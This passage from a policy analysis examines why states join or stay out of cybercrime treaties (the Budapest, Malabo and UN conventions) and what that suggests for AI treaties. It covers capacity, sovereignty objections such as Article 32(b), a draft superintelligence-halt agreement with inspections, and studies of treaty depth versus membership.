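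The argument about incapacity concerns states that have already joined a treaty. It extends to ratification only if governments stay out because they expect to fall short and want to avoid a breach. Some governments do seem to reason this way when they hold back laws that their police could not apply. But such caution should matter more for Budapest, where a state needs at least a draft law to be invited, than for Malabo, which a state can join first and implement later. Incapacity therefore explains poor compliance with Malabo better than it explains Malabo's short list of parties.

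A capable government may also fail to ratify because someone at home blocks the treaty. Political scientists use the term "veto player" for a person or body that must agree before a policy can change. George Tsebelis argued in *Veto Players* (2002) that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows and as their preferences move further apart. Edward Mansfield, Helen Milner and Jon Pevehouse applied the idea to trade in *Vetoing Co-operation* (2007) and found that countries with more veto players were less likely to conclude preferential trade agreements.

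A treaty can go unratified because veto players oppose it or because the state lacks capacity, and the remedies differ. Training helps an understaffed ministry, while a reservation or a concession may win over a hostile one. Kenya's Assembly has rejected only one of the 30 treaty items it has decided since late 2022, a package of three Hague conventions on family law. Members may still have power, because a government may decide not to table a treaty it expects them to reject. In South Africa, the executive itself was the obstacle, and the matter never reached a parliamentary vote.

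The early parties to the Malabo Convention give the veto-player theory little support. Senegal, Mauritius and Ghana were among the first five, and all three have competitive elections and parliaments that can obstruct a government. This is only a rough check because there are so few cases. Vetoes could also matter more for a treaty that threatened stronger domestic interests.

### Laws without ratification

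The strongest evidence against the capacity explanation is that many countries have passed the laws a treaty requires without joining it. Paul Kimumwe of CIPESA, a digital policy organisation in Uganda, counts 40 African countries with data protection laws and 16 that have ratified Malabo, so at least 24 have passed such a law without ratifying the treaty. Their officials can evidently draft a long technical statute and get it through parliament, which is harder than processing a ratification.

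The 24 may still not be ready for the parts of Malabo on electronic transactions and cybercrime. A data protection law also doesn't guarantee a working regulator. As Kimumwe points out, many African data protection authorities have no clear source of funding, and some answer to political appointees. So the figures show that many governments can pass data protection laws, but they are much weaker evidence of whether those governments can enforce them.

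Cybercrime law gives a similar but less clear-cut result. The table uses the Council of Europe's figures for December 2025. The last column includes parties to the Budapest Convention and states that have signed it or been invited to join.

| Region | UN members | Crimes largely in law | Investigative powers largely in law | Party, signatory or invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 34 | 27 | 18 |
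| Americas | 35 | 24 | 19 | 18 |
| Asia | 42 | 21 | 12 | 8 |
| Europe | 48 | 46 | 37 | 46 |
| Oceania | 14 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| World | 193 | 134 | 104 | 97 |

The Budapest Convention had 81 parties at the time, so at least 53 states had most of its offences in their domestic law without belonging to it. The gap is narrower when comparing the 104 states that have the investigative powers, which are the more demanding part, with the 97 that have a formal link to the treaty. Africa has the widest gap of any region, with 27 states that have the powers and 18 that have a link.

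In Europe the mismatch runs the other way. All but one of the 46 linked states are parties, yet only 37 European states have the powers largely in place. At least eight European parties must therefore lack some of the law that the convention requires. A state can join without the full legislation, just as it can legislate without joining. (The Council's assessments are rough, and it warns that investigative powers are sometimes hard to identify without closer study.)

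Changes over time fit the capacity explanation better. The number of African states with most of the investigative powers rose from 5 in January 2013 to 16 in February 2020 and 27 in December 2025. The number with a link to Budapest on the same dates rose from 3 to 10 to 18. The number linked in 2025 is close to the number that had the powers nearly six years earlier, as would happen if countries usually wrote their laws first and turned to the treaty some years later. The totals don't show whether the same countries did both, but some of those that now have laws and no treaty may be partway through the process.

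Kiribati, a Pacific island state with a very small administration, took this route. According to the Council of Europe, whose staff supported the work, Kiribati began to reform its cybercrime law in December 2020, adopted the new law in July 2022, received an invitation in June 2023 and became a party in June 2024, three and a half years after it started. A small administration evidently need not keep a country out for long if its government wants to join and has outside help.

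### Readiness before treaties

Some writers think the number of ratifications is the wrong concern. In allAfrica's *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026), Fundi Skweyiya-Gushu argues that Africa already has enough legal frameworks but its institutions are not ready to work together. Evidence of a single fraud may be spread among a mobile-money provider, a bank, a telephone company and a cryptocurrency exchange in several countries. If responsibilities are unclear, criminals can move the money before investigators have collected the evidence. Skweyiya-Gushu wants regular continental exercises in which police, banks and regulators practise responding to a simulated attack.

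The article's main example is Operation Serengeti 2.0, which Interpol coordinated from June to August 2025. Authorities from 18 African countries and the United Kingdom made 1,209 arrests and recovered $97.4 million. Most African states belonged to neither cybercrime treaty at the time, which shows that police forces can do a good deal together before their governments ratify a treaty.

But after an arrest, prosecutors still need evidence that a court will accept, and they usually need a legal basis to request it from a foreign company or police force. Skweyiya-Gushu concedes that investigations still require lawful powers, admissible evidence and safeguards. Chatham House's *The AU took important action on cybersecurity at its 2024 summit* (2024) adds that African states may struggle to develop a coherent cybersecurity agenda without wider ratification. A treaty can also help a government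 prepare, since a government that must name a contact point has to decide who will do that job.

The readiness argument is most persuasive as advice on what to do first. If a finance ministry could fund only a forensic laboratory or a ratification campaign, the laboratory would probably help catch more criminals. Governments rarely have to choose only one, because ratification costs little compared with the institutions a treaty calls for. A government that puts readiness first may still join years later than it could have, and an observer who looked only at the list of parties could mistake its caution for opposition.

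### The work an AI treaty would add

The AI Framework Convention would require more ongoing work than a cybercrime treaty. A country can adapt its list of computer crimes from an existing model and then leave it largely unchanged for years. Article 16 of the AI convention requires each party to maintain measures for assessing and reducing risks. These measures must apply repeatedly throughout a system's life and include monitoring, documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use. Each party must also consider whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban.

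Suppose the health ministry of a small country buys software that decides which patients a specialist sees first. Someone has to ask how the software could treat patients unfairly, get enough information from a supplier that is probably foreign, record the answers, and check again after a major update. Patients need a way to complain, and whoever handles the complaints must understand the system well enough to judge them. The tax office and the police would have to do the same for their own systems. Few small administrations have staff with these skills, and people who have them can often earn more elsewhere.

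The convention's flexibility would reduce the burden. Parties may match their measures to the severity and probability of the harm, so a spelling checker needs little or no attention. They may also give the oversight role to an existing body, most obviously a data protection authority. But the convention requires overseers to be independent and have adequate powers, expertise and resources, and many African data protection authorities already lack money and independence.

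Independence could be the hardest of these conditions to meet. In *Priorities for Africa*, Tombe and Kilungu describe networks of accounts that used AI-generated images to promote pro-government messages during Kenya's 2024 tax protests. They argue that AI governance needs states that follow their own rules. In such a case, an overseer would have to investigate the government that funds it, which technical training alone would not make possible.

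Budgets for AI policy are also small. Kenya has estimated that its national AI strategy will cost 152 billion shillings over five years, or about 30 billion a year, while most other African countries with an AI strategy have published no cost estimate. Kimumwe found that Kenya's 2026/27 budget set aside nothing specifically for the strategy. The budget gave the whole information technology sector 8.6 billion, mainly for broadband, digital skills and putting government services online. Rwanda and Ethiopia have each divided responsibility for AI among several agencies, so if either joined an AI agreement, its government would first have to decide which agency is responsible for each duty.

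Kenya's AI legislation is also at an early stage. In December 2026 a Senate committee recommended that the chamber not proceed with an Artificial Intelligence Bill and said a law should wait for a national policy (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*). Kenya could in theory ratify the AI convention first and legislate afterwards, but within two years of becoming a party it would have to report on how it was carrying out the treaty. That is not much time to write a policy, pass a law and find the people to enforce it.

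## Sovereignty objections

A government can have all the staff and laws it needs and still refuse a treaty because it thinks the treaty would take over decisions that belong to the state. South Africa, for example, complained that it would have little influence over the Budapest Convention. Governments usually call this sovereignty, but the word covers three complaints. A government may object that foreign police can reach data or evidence on its territory, that other countries wrote the rules and will keep changing them, or that outsiders, such as an international court, could judge what it does at home. These complaints need different remedies. Giving India a seat at the negotiations, for instance, would not stop foreign police from reading data on Indian servers.

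### Article 32(b) and foreign access to data

Police who want evidence from a computer in another country normally ask that country's authorities, who decide whether to help and then collect the data under their own law. This procedure, called mutual legal assistance, respects the principle that a state's officers may use their powers only on its own territory. Article 32(b) of the Budapest Convention makes an exception by letting police in one party obtain data stored in another without asking its government, if someone with lawful authority to disclose the data agrees.

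The Council of Europe's *T-CY Guidance Note # 3 Transborder access to data (Article 32)* (2014), written by the committee that oversees the convention, gives an example. Police lawfully arrest a suspected drug trafficker whose mailbox is open on a phone. The suspect agrees to let them look through the account, and the police are sure that the messages are on a server in another country that is party to the convention. They may then read the messages, and they may tell the other government but don't have to.

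Several conditions limit this power. The police must be working on a specific criminal case and follow the same legal standards as at home. They must also know that the data is in another party, so the article doesn't apply if the server is in a non-member state or if nobody knows where it is. They may not force or trick the person into consenting. In most parties the consent must also be explicit, and accepting a website's terms and conditions might not be enough. An email company probably can't consent on a customer's behalf, because it holds the messages but does not own them.

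Russia helped draft the Budapest Convention as a member of the Council of Europe, but it objected to Article 32(b) and never signed. A presidential order of November 2005 made Russia's signature depend on a possible revision of the article, on the grounds that it might damage states' sovereignty and security and their citizens' rights. Vladimir Putin cancelled the order in 2008, according to the Computer Crime Research Center's *Putin defies Convention on Cybercrime* (2008). An executive at one Russian technology firm called the demand for a revision reasonable, while an executive at another could not see how signing would reduce Russia's sovereignty. Russia could not join and exclude the article, because the convention allows no reservations to Article 32, as Eurojust (2024), the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, notes.

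India has a similar objection. Samuel (2019), writing for a defence research institute in New Delhi, said that India and several other countries saw a "dilution of sovereignty" in cross-border investigations done without the permission of the country holding the data. According to EU Cyber Direct, India also thinks the convention's ordinary procedure for mutual legal assistance is too weak, because it does not firmly commit states to cooperate. These complaints are compatible, since India wants foreign police to get permission before they collect data in India and would like other governments to promise more help when it requests data from them.

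The Council of Europe wrote its guidance note partly to "reassure third parties", and it does answer the more alarming readings of Article 32(b). The article gives foreign police no right to hack into a computer, and it doesn't apply to data in a state that has not joined. But the note is not binding, as Eurojust says, and its account of consent has a weakness. According to a footnote, some countries treat consent as voluntary even when a suspect gives it to avoid charges or get a shorter prison sentence. More fundamentally, the article's purpose is to remove the state's veto, so the Council can't answer that objection by showing that the power is narrow.

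But staying out of the convention gives a state little protection. The Council of Europe's *Transborder access and jurisdiction* (2012) found that police in many countries were already obtaining data from computers abroad, often in ways that went beyond Article 32(b). The article neither authorises nor forbids these other methods. A government that refuses to join over Article 32(b) avoids approving one limited form of access, but its police lose the other cooperation the treaty offers.

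Alexander Seger, a former secretary of the committee that oversees the convention, doubts that Article 32(b) was Russia's real reason for staying out. In Just Security in October 2025, Seger pointed out that the justice and interior ministers of the G8, a group of large economies that then included Russia, had agreed on much the same principle in Moscow in 1999. Seger thinks Russia stayed out because most parties did not share its belief in state control of information, and because it had little interest in effective cooperation against cybercrime.

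The evidence is mixed. A G8 principle does not bind a state as a treaty does, and the Moscow version advised police to consider notifying the other country, while the convention omits that advice. The 2005 order also suggests that at least part of the Russian government was willing to join on different terms. Russia may well have had both reasons, since a government that wants little cooperation has no incentive to compromise over one article.

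### Treaties that other governments wrote

Some developing countries came to see the Budapest Convention as "in name and spirit a European convention" because only four states outside the Council of Europe helped draft it, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Budapest to Hanoi* (2025). Some former colonies also thought it paid too little attention to state sovereignty.

The Weekend Leader's *India can't be guest member of EU Budapest Convention* (2018) reports that India's cyber security coordinator, Gulshan Rai, complained at a conference that year that the founding members would make and change the law, while India could join but take no part in either. He was right about the original text but overstated the problem with later changes, because every party has a seat on the committee that oversees the convention. Like South Africa's government, Rai mistook the treaty for a product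 of the European Union.

Brazil also called the convention biased towards the West and complained of having no part in drafting it, but later joined. It began the process of accession in December 2019, after the Council of Europe invited it, according to EU Cyber Direct, and is now a party. The treaty had not been rewritten, but a new Brazilian government had taken office that January, so the change of position may have had more to do with Brazilian politics than with the strength of the complaint. Still, a government can evidently drop this objection once it wants what the treaty offers.

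Many more countries helped write the UN Cybercrime Convention. Russia proposed the talks, and China, which is not even an observer to the Budapest Convention, consistently supported Russia's efforts, according to EU Cyber Direct. The General Assembly resolution that launched the talks in 2019 passed even though more countries opposed it or abstained than voted for it, as the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes. Every UN member could then take part, and many governments that had voted against the talks joined them. Algeria chaired the drafting committee.

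Yet Seger says that the core provisions of the text they produced, on crimes, investigative powers and international cooperation, are copied from the Budapest Convention, and Chatham House also calls Budapest a main source of guidance. Governments that had rejected a European treaty therefore signed one with much the same contents. They may have cared more about taking part in the negotiations than about the rules. But the UN convention also has no equivalent of Article 32(b), and it includes an article on protecting state sovereignty. Because the negotiators and the contents both changed, it isn't possible to tell from the signatures which mattered more.

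Outside authorship does not appear to be the main obstacle for African governments. If it were, the Malabo Convention should have been the easiest of the three treaties for them to accept, because they adopted it through the African Union, where no outside state has a vote. But Algeria and Nigeria, which Chatham House names among the leaders of the UN talks, had still not ratified Malabo by October 2025.

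Several African delegations mentioned the inadequacy of the Malabo Convention when they explained their support for a UN treaty. They also pushed for clearer duties to provide technical assistance, which a treaty can do little about unless it includes rich countries. The Malabo Convention also places no duty on authorities in Asia or Europe if someone in Asia uses a server in Europe to defraud a bank's customers in Lagos.

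A few capable diplomats can lead treaty talks by chairing a committee or proposing amendments, and their country gains influence straight away. Egypt, for example, proposed adding blackmail to the list of crimes, while Nigeria suggested cyber terrorism, online stalking and tampering with cash machines. Ratification, however, depends on ministries and parliaments at home, many of which had paid little attention to Malabo. Taking part in the drafting may encourage governments to sign, but no African country has ratified the UN convention so far, so there is little sign that it speeds up ratification.

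### What Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam refused

Reservations are better evidence of what governments object to than speeches, because reservations have legal effect. The three states that have ratified the UN convention opted out of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, and attached other conditions, which the Dutch Treaty Database publishes in full.

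| State | Crimes and liability | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijan | Hacking is a crime only if the offender breaches security to obtain data or has another dishonest or criminal intent. Damaging data is a crime only if it causes serious harm, and the same goes for most misuse of hacking tools. | Accepts the convention as a legal basis for extradition |
| Qatar | Refuses the articles on online child sexual abuse material, grooming, and sharing intimate images without consent | No conditions |
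| Vietnam | Companies are criminally liable only where its own criminal code says so | Applies the convention through its own law, cooperation agreements and reciprocity; extradites under it only to parties that do the same |

Azerbaijan's conditions on crimes are fairly minor. It used options in the convention to fit the treaty to its domestic law. Qatar went further and rejected three articles entirely, saying that they contradict Islamic law, its legislation and its social and cultural values. The reservation means that Qatar accepts no international duty to define these crimes in the convention's terms, though the conduct may still be illegal there. No other state had objected to the reservation by May 2026.

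None of the three governments refused the articles on investigative powers or on sharing evidence, although Vietnam insists on reciprocity and separate agreements, which could limit the help it gives. The three governments seem more willing to promise help to foreign police than to let a foreign court decide whether they kept that promise.

The court clause is milder than it may sound. Just Security's *The UN Cybercrime Convention* explains that governments must first try to negotiate a settlement, then submit the dispute to arbitration. One of them may go to the ICJ only if they can't agree on how to organise the arbitration within six months. A state can opt out with a declaration when it joins, but it then can't bring cases against others. The Budapest Convention also allows disputes to go to the ICJ, but only if both sides agree.

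Because states can opt out this easily, the prospect of outside judgment probably deters few of them from joining the UN convention. Three ratifications are too few to support much more than that, especially as none of the three governments is a liberal democracy. Russia accepted similar court clauses in the UN treaties on organised crime and corruption, but Meduza reports that it plans to ratify the cybercrime convention with reservations. The content of those reservations was still unknown in August 2026.

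Parties still face some outside scrutiny through periodic reviews of how they implement the convention, although the reviews carry no penalties. The convention also contains human rights safeguards, which some governments saw as interference in their domestic affairs. Russia's Mission to the UN (2022) told the negotiators that they were writing "a specialized legal treaty, not a human rights convention", and asked for the safeguards to be balanced with national sovereignty and non-interference.

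Iran, with support from Russia and others, tried to delete a clause that bars reading the convention as permitting the suppression of rights, and the entire article on safeguards for investigative powers. More than 100 countries voted against each deletion. Iran and Russia both signed the convention anyway.

### Critics who fear too much state power

Human rights groups have the opposite worry, that the UN convention gives governments too much power over people and needs more outside judgment. They are most concerned about the scope of its evidence rules. The convention defines far fewer crimes than Russia's 2021 draft, which covered extremism and "subversive" activity. But it lets governments share electronic evidence about any serious crime, defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years, even if the crime doesn't involve computers. If an act is a serious crime in two countries,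 investigators in one can ask the other to intercept a suspect's communications.

The Record's *US declines to join more than 70 countries* describes fears that authoritarian governments will use these powers against critics and protesters, including those who have fled abroad. Raman Jit Singh Chima of Access Now, a digital rights organisation, said the convention justifies "cyber authoritarianism at home and transnational repression across borders". Technology companies object that it could criminalise security researchers, who break into systems to find flaws before attackers do.

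Supporters of the convention can point to its safeguards. A state may refuse a request if it has substantial grounds for believing that the purpose is to punish someone for political opinions, religion, ethnic origin or similar reasons. Russia and its allies tried to remove this right and failed. But the convention doesn't require states to refuse such requests, so the safeguard protects a dissident who has fled abroad only if the host government chooses to use it.

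Weak safeguards matter more where domestic law is already broad. Chatham House cites a 2020 ruling by a regional court that parts of Nigeria's Cybercrime Act could restrict free expression and privacy. Like the UN convention, the Budapest Convention requires its parties to have interception powers, so the danger isn't unique to the UN text. However, states need the existing parties' agreement to join Budapest, but not to join the UN convention.

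These critics make the treaty-writer's task harder because stronger rights clauses might reassure a parliament in a democracy but put off a government that dislikes outside scrutiny, and weaker clauses would do the reverse. Many democracies, including Britain, France, Brazil and Australia, have signed despite the criticism, but the objections will be harder to overcome when parliaments debate ratification. The United States has not signed, but its State Department cited only a continuing review.

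### How much sovereignty explains

The Budapest Convention has kept gaining members, and all the newest ones come from outside the Council of Europe. Seger writes of a surge in interest and membership since 2022, though the overall numbers look more like steady growth than a surge. Even steady growth is hard to explain if most governments outside Europe find Article 32(b) unacceptable, because the convention should then have stopped growing once the European states had joined.

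The objection may still be sincere, because the states that feel it most strongly never apply. Three-quarters of the UN members outside the Council of Europe have not joined, and few of them have explained why. The known objectors include India and China, which together have about a third of the world's population. Sovereignty may therefore account for only a small share of the non-members, but one that includes much of their combined population and power.

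A government can object to foreign access to data, to the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, or to its own lack of influence without making all three complaints. Azerbaijan belongs to the Budapest Convention, so it already accepts the foreign access allowed by Article 32(b), but it refused the court's jurisdiction under the UN convention. Russia took full part in drafting the Budapest Convention and objected to foreign access. South Africa also helped draft it but objected to its lack of influence.

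The UN convention comes close to testing whether sovereignty objections kept states out of the Budapest Convention. It left out Article 32(b), opened the drafting to all states and made the court optional. Russia and China signed it on the opening day, and India followed in September 2026. India's signature fits the sovereignty explanation well, because India had objected to both Article 32(b) and its own exclusion from the Budapest drafting. Russia's signature is weaker evidence, because Russia had asked for the treaty. None of the three had ratified it by early December 2026. If India and China ratify in the next few years, sovereignty was probably a real barrier to their joining Budapest. If they do not, they may have been less interested in a binding treaty than their objections implied.

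Sovereignty objections explain much less about the Malabo Convention. It gives foreign police no power like the one in Article 32(b) of the Budapest Convention, and African governments adopted it themselves, yet most of them have not joined. A few capable states with strong views can keep a treaty from becoming universal, but their objections do little to explain why a government with no complaint still takes ten years to ratify.

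### Foreign inspectors in AI data centres

The AI Framework Convention raises few of these problems. It gives foreign officials no power to search for data or inspect a laboratory, and it lets parties exempt national security. The most likely objection is the one India made to the Budapest Convention, that it had no part in the drafting. China, India and every African country were absent from the group of states that drafted the AI convention, so their governments could object on the same grounds.

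A frontier AI agreement would require far more. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a full draft of one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than humans at every mental task. The draft would ban training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a level that some leading models had already passed in 2025. Training between 1% of that limit and the limit itself would need approval. The United States and China would lead the coalition that enforces the rules.

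Foreign access would be constant under this draft. Within 120 days, each party would have to list every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and keep the chips at declared sites. Inspectors and cameras could watch those sites continuously. Before a training run that needs approval, the developer would show officials all its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing. American and Chinese officials could also interview researchers and place auditors inside some organisations. If someone reported a secret project, the host country would have 24 hours to open the site to a special inspection.

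Russia would not accept even Article 32(b), which covers one person's data, with that person's consent. The draft does contain some protections for secrets. Inspectors could not remove data or storage devices from a training site, and military and intelligence facilities could have less intrusive checks. A country would have to approve the members of any special inspection team and would face at most 20 special inspections a year. These limits might make the duties tolerable to a government that already wanted the agreement, but they would hardly persuade one that regarded its AI systems as military secrets.

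The complaint about rules written by others would be even stronger here. An executive council, at first made up only of the United States and China, could amend the agreement for every party. Other governments could make suggestions, but the council could ignore them. India worried that the founders of the Budapest Convention would change the rules without it, and under this draft that would be the normal procedure. Scher and colleagues expect that the council might admit other powerful states, and they defend its small size as a way to make decisions quickly. Speed is a reasonable aim when the technology changes so fast, but most governments would have to accept future duties that they could not vote on.

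The same council would judge whether a country had broken the agreement. It could then demand that the country give up its AI hardware, call for sanctions, or, as a last resort, recommend sabotage or military strikes. Because the council acts only by consensus, neither the United States nor China could be found in violation without its own consent under the current text. No other party would initially have that protection. Staying out would not remove the risk of force, because the draft also allows it against non-members that try to build superintelligence. A government that does not join the Budapest Convention only forgoes its benefits, but refusing to join this agreement could bring foreign pressure or even an attack.

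Human rights critics would also have plenty to object to. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could misuse the monitoring of researchers and the concentration of chips in a few places for authoritarian ends. They reply that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be a greater threat to freedom, and they suggest narrow legal powers and more transparency as safeguards. That reply would be less convincing to a legislator who doubts that superintelligence will arrive soon, and who would therefore see the surveillance as a certain harm with a speculative benefit.

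Sovereignty objections do not make an AI agreement impossible. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has 191 parties, although it lets five states keep nuclear weapons and requires the rest to accept inspections. Governments will evidently give up a good deal of sovereignty when they fear the alternative enough. But the states that rejected these terms included those that most wanted nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and acquired them, and North Korea withdrew and did the same.

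The Budapest Convention can be useful without Russia, China and India, because each new member makes some investigations easier. A ban on superintelligence would be much less likely to work if countries stayed out. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped on its own, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries stopped without enforcing the ban elsewhere, the next country would probably need only a couple of years. The governments most able to build such systems are also among those with the most secrets to protect from inspectors, so even if many smaller states were willing to join, that would be little evidence that the agreement could work.

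## Demanding obligations and weak enforcement

A government that has no objection in principle to a treaty must still decide whether its duties are worth accepting. Political scientists use "depth" to mean how far a treaty requires states to change what they would otherwise do, and many expect deeper treaties to attract fewer members. Strong enforcement could either deter governments from joining or encourage them to join. A government may avoid a treaty that could punish it, but it may also avoid one that can't punish other members, since it would then have to follow rules that they could ignore. Both predictions could be right about different governments, because those that expect to obey have reason to want strong enforcement and those that expect to fall short have reason to fear it.

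### Why a treaty might stop at four members

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) models a problem in which countries can benefit from each other's efforts, such as cuts in pollution, without making any themselves. If z countries make the effort, each of them gets −c + dz, where c is the cost of its own effort and d is its gain from each country's effort, including its own. A country that makes no effort gets bz, where b is its gain from the effort of each country that does.

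Suppose the effort costs a country 10 and gives every country in the world 3, so c is 10 and b and d are both 3.

| Countries making the effort | Payoff to each of them | Payoff to a country that does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7 | 3 |
| 2 | −4 | 6 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |

Members of a treaty decide together whether to act, and in this version of the model they always keep their word. Three members would lose 1 each by acting, so they would agree to do nothing. Four members would gain 2 each. If one left, the other three would stop acting and it would get 0 instead of 2, so it stays. A fifth member would get 5, but if it left, the other four would keep acting and it would get 12, so it does better outside.

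The stable number of members is the smallest whole number greater than c/d. Here c/d is 10/3, so the stable number is four, however many countries there are in the world. In a world of 200 countries, four would make the effort and the other 196 would get 12 each without making it. If all 200 made it, each would get 590, so the four-member treaty delivers only 2% of the possible gain.

The model allows very large treaties, but only where there is little to gain from them. If each country's effort costs it 149 and gives every country 1, countries gain from acting together only when at least 150 take part. All 150 then have a reason to stay in, but each gains only 1.

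Stronger enforcement among the members would not help, because the model already assumes that they comply perfectly. Barrett also considers countries that face the same choice repeatedly and can punish a cheat by withholding their own efforts until it makes amends. Among four countries, the three that punish get 3 each from the cheat's effort, while forgiving it at once would give them 2 each, so they carry out the threat. Among five, punishing still gives them 3 each, but forgiving gives them 5, so they would rather forgive, and a country that foresees this has no reason to fear punishment. Barrett concludes that cooperation is limited by countries that free-ride, enjoying the benefits without contributing, and not by members that break their promises.

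The Budapest Convention's 82 parties do not refute this, because a country outside it has no right to the help with evidence that members give each other. Staying out therefore does not bring the free payoff of 12 in the table. Barrett says that the model does not suit trade agreements, whose members can also withhold the benefits from outsiders. The model better fits an agreement to halt dangerous AI development, because the halt would also make countries that never signed safer.

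### High compliance with modest promises

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agree with Chayes and Chayes that states mostly keep their treaty commitments. But they think this may show only that states choose treaties that are easy to keep, not that punishment is unnecessary.

They compare the mistake to that of a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75% less than before, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make about the same number of mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music. Similarly, governments that can't enforce a demanding treaty may write an undemanding one and then comply with it.

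A model by Downs and colleagues of two countries with 100% tariffs shows why more demanding agreements need heavier penalties. As the agreed tariff cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty. With the values they chose, the threat of suspending cooperation for two periods is enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent suspension can't deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%.

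Several well-known agreements are shallow by this measure. SALT II, a 1979 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, required both to reduce their missile launchers and bombers but allowed their total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Most of the reduction in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. Trade rules did become much more demanding, and enforcement grew with them. Before the World Trade Organization took over, the country that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once. Now retaliation goes ahead unless every member votes against it.

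Oil tankers are a more ambiguous case. Until 1978 an international regime limited how much oil they could discharge at sea, and they discharged three to thirty times the limit or more. New rules then required separate ballast tanks, which were easier to inspect. Ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, costing the operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. Downs and colleagues credit both the penalty and the easier inspection, but the two changed together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

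The deep arms cuts at the end of the Cold War are a problem for this argument, because one treaty reduced American and Soviet warheads by 40% with no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so a comparison with its earlier behaviour overstates what the treaty changed. They are probably right, but the argument is hard to disprove if deep treaties can be reclassified as shallow in this way.

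They are more cautious about membership. They suspect that many deep agreements are small because a treaty can begin with a few committed states that set and enforce high standards among themselves. They say they do not know whether states must choose between depth and wide membership.

The argument applies quite well to the Budapest Convention, because the convention's draft-law requirement favours states that have already made much of the necessary legal change. Good compliance by these states would be weak evidence that the convention could hold members to harder obligations.

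### Testing depth against membership

In the largest test, *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues counted the ratifications that 211 global environmental treaties and protocols had received by 2006. They recorded each text's features and controlled for its subject and how long it had been open. The table gives the estimated difference in ratifications between treaties with each feature and those without it.

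| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% | Yes |
| Monitoring | +6% | No |
| Enforcement | +6% | No |
| Dispute settlement | +29% | Yes |
| Its own secretariat | −34% | Yes |
| Assistance for any party | +79% | Yes |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% | Yes |

States therefore seem to mind precise duties more than provisions for checking or enforcing them. The negative figure for secretariats may also reflect depth, because treaties that create a new body tend to be more ambitious. That figure is no longer significant if protocols are left out of the sample.

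The estimated effect of enforcement provisions is imprecise, compatible with anything from about 22% fewer ratifications to 44% more. The data also record only whether a treaty has an enforcement provision, not how severe it is. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that many of these provisions may be little more than nominal, in which case governments would have no reason to fear them.

The study also has a selection problem, because it covers only treaties that negotiators completed. Negotiators who expect strong enforcement to drive states away will leave it out, and the treaties that would have had the fewest members may never get written. The study therefore probably understates how much demanding targets deter states. Bernauer and colleagues make this point and add that the estimated effect of enforcement could be biased in the same way.

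In Gilligan's (2004) model, more demanding obligations reduce a treaty's membership only if every member has to adopt the same policy. If states can take on duties of different sizes, a reluctant one can join at a low level without lowering the others' obligations. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change worked this way, setting emission targets only for a listed group of countries. Bernauer and colleagues' model predicts 64 ratifications for Kyoto based on its features, but the protocol had 109. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a paper on the world trade system, also notes that the few comparisons across treaties have found little support for a trade-off between depth and membership.

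Environmental treaties rarely affect a state's ability to defend itself. Karlas (2023), in *State commitments and inhumane conventional weapons*, studied three treaties that do, using survival analysis, which estimates what makes a state more or less likely to ratify at a given time if it hasn't already. Karlas argues that democracies join more readily, as do states in regions where many others have joined, while states in dangerous surroundings delay or stay out. The strength of these effects depends on what security a state would give up under the treaty.

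Membership of the three treaties doesn't consistently fall as their obligations become more demanding. The oldest, from 1980, regulates several kinds of weapon through separate protocols, and 125 of 197 eligible states had joined it after four decades. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines had 164 parties, although a complete ban is surely more demanding. The 2008 ban on cluster munitions had only 110. Many of the states outside these treaties own the weapons they cover, so even the high total for mines leaves out some of the states whose membership would change the most.

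A third test looks at states that signed a treaty but did not ratify it. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) used an Uppsala University database of 128 arms control agreements. It found no significant link between the share of signatories that fail to ratify an agreement and the number of verification methods in it, or whether it has procedures for compliance and disputes. If anything, the share was slightly smaller for agreements with more verification.

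The analysis came out of a two-day research event, and its measure misses part of the effect. A government that dislikes inspections may never sign, so it would not count as a signatory that failed to ratify. The result is more useful as evidence about what happens after signature. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suspect that domestic politics causes the gap between signature and ratification, and they point to the two-thirds vote that the US Senate requires for a treaty. They base this on individual cases and earlier research, since finding no effect of treaty design can't show what causes the gap.

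Together, the three studies provide some evidence that demanding obligations reduce membership, but almost none that enforcement provisions do. However, most of these treaties have only mild enforcement, so the studies provide little evidence of how governments would respond to severe penalties.

### What happens to a party that falls short

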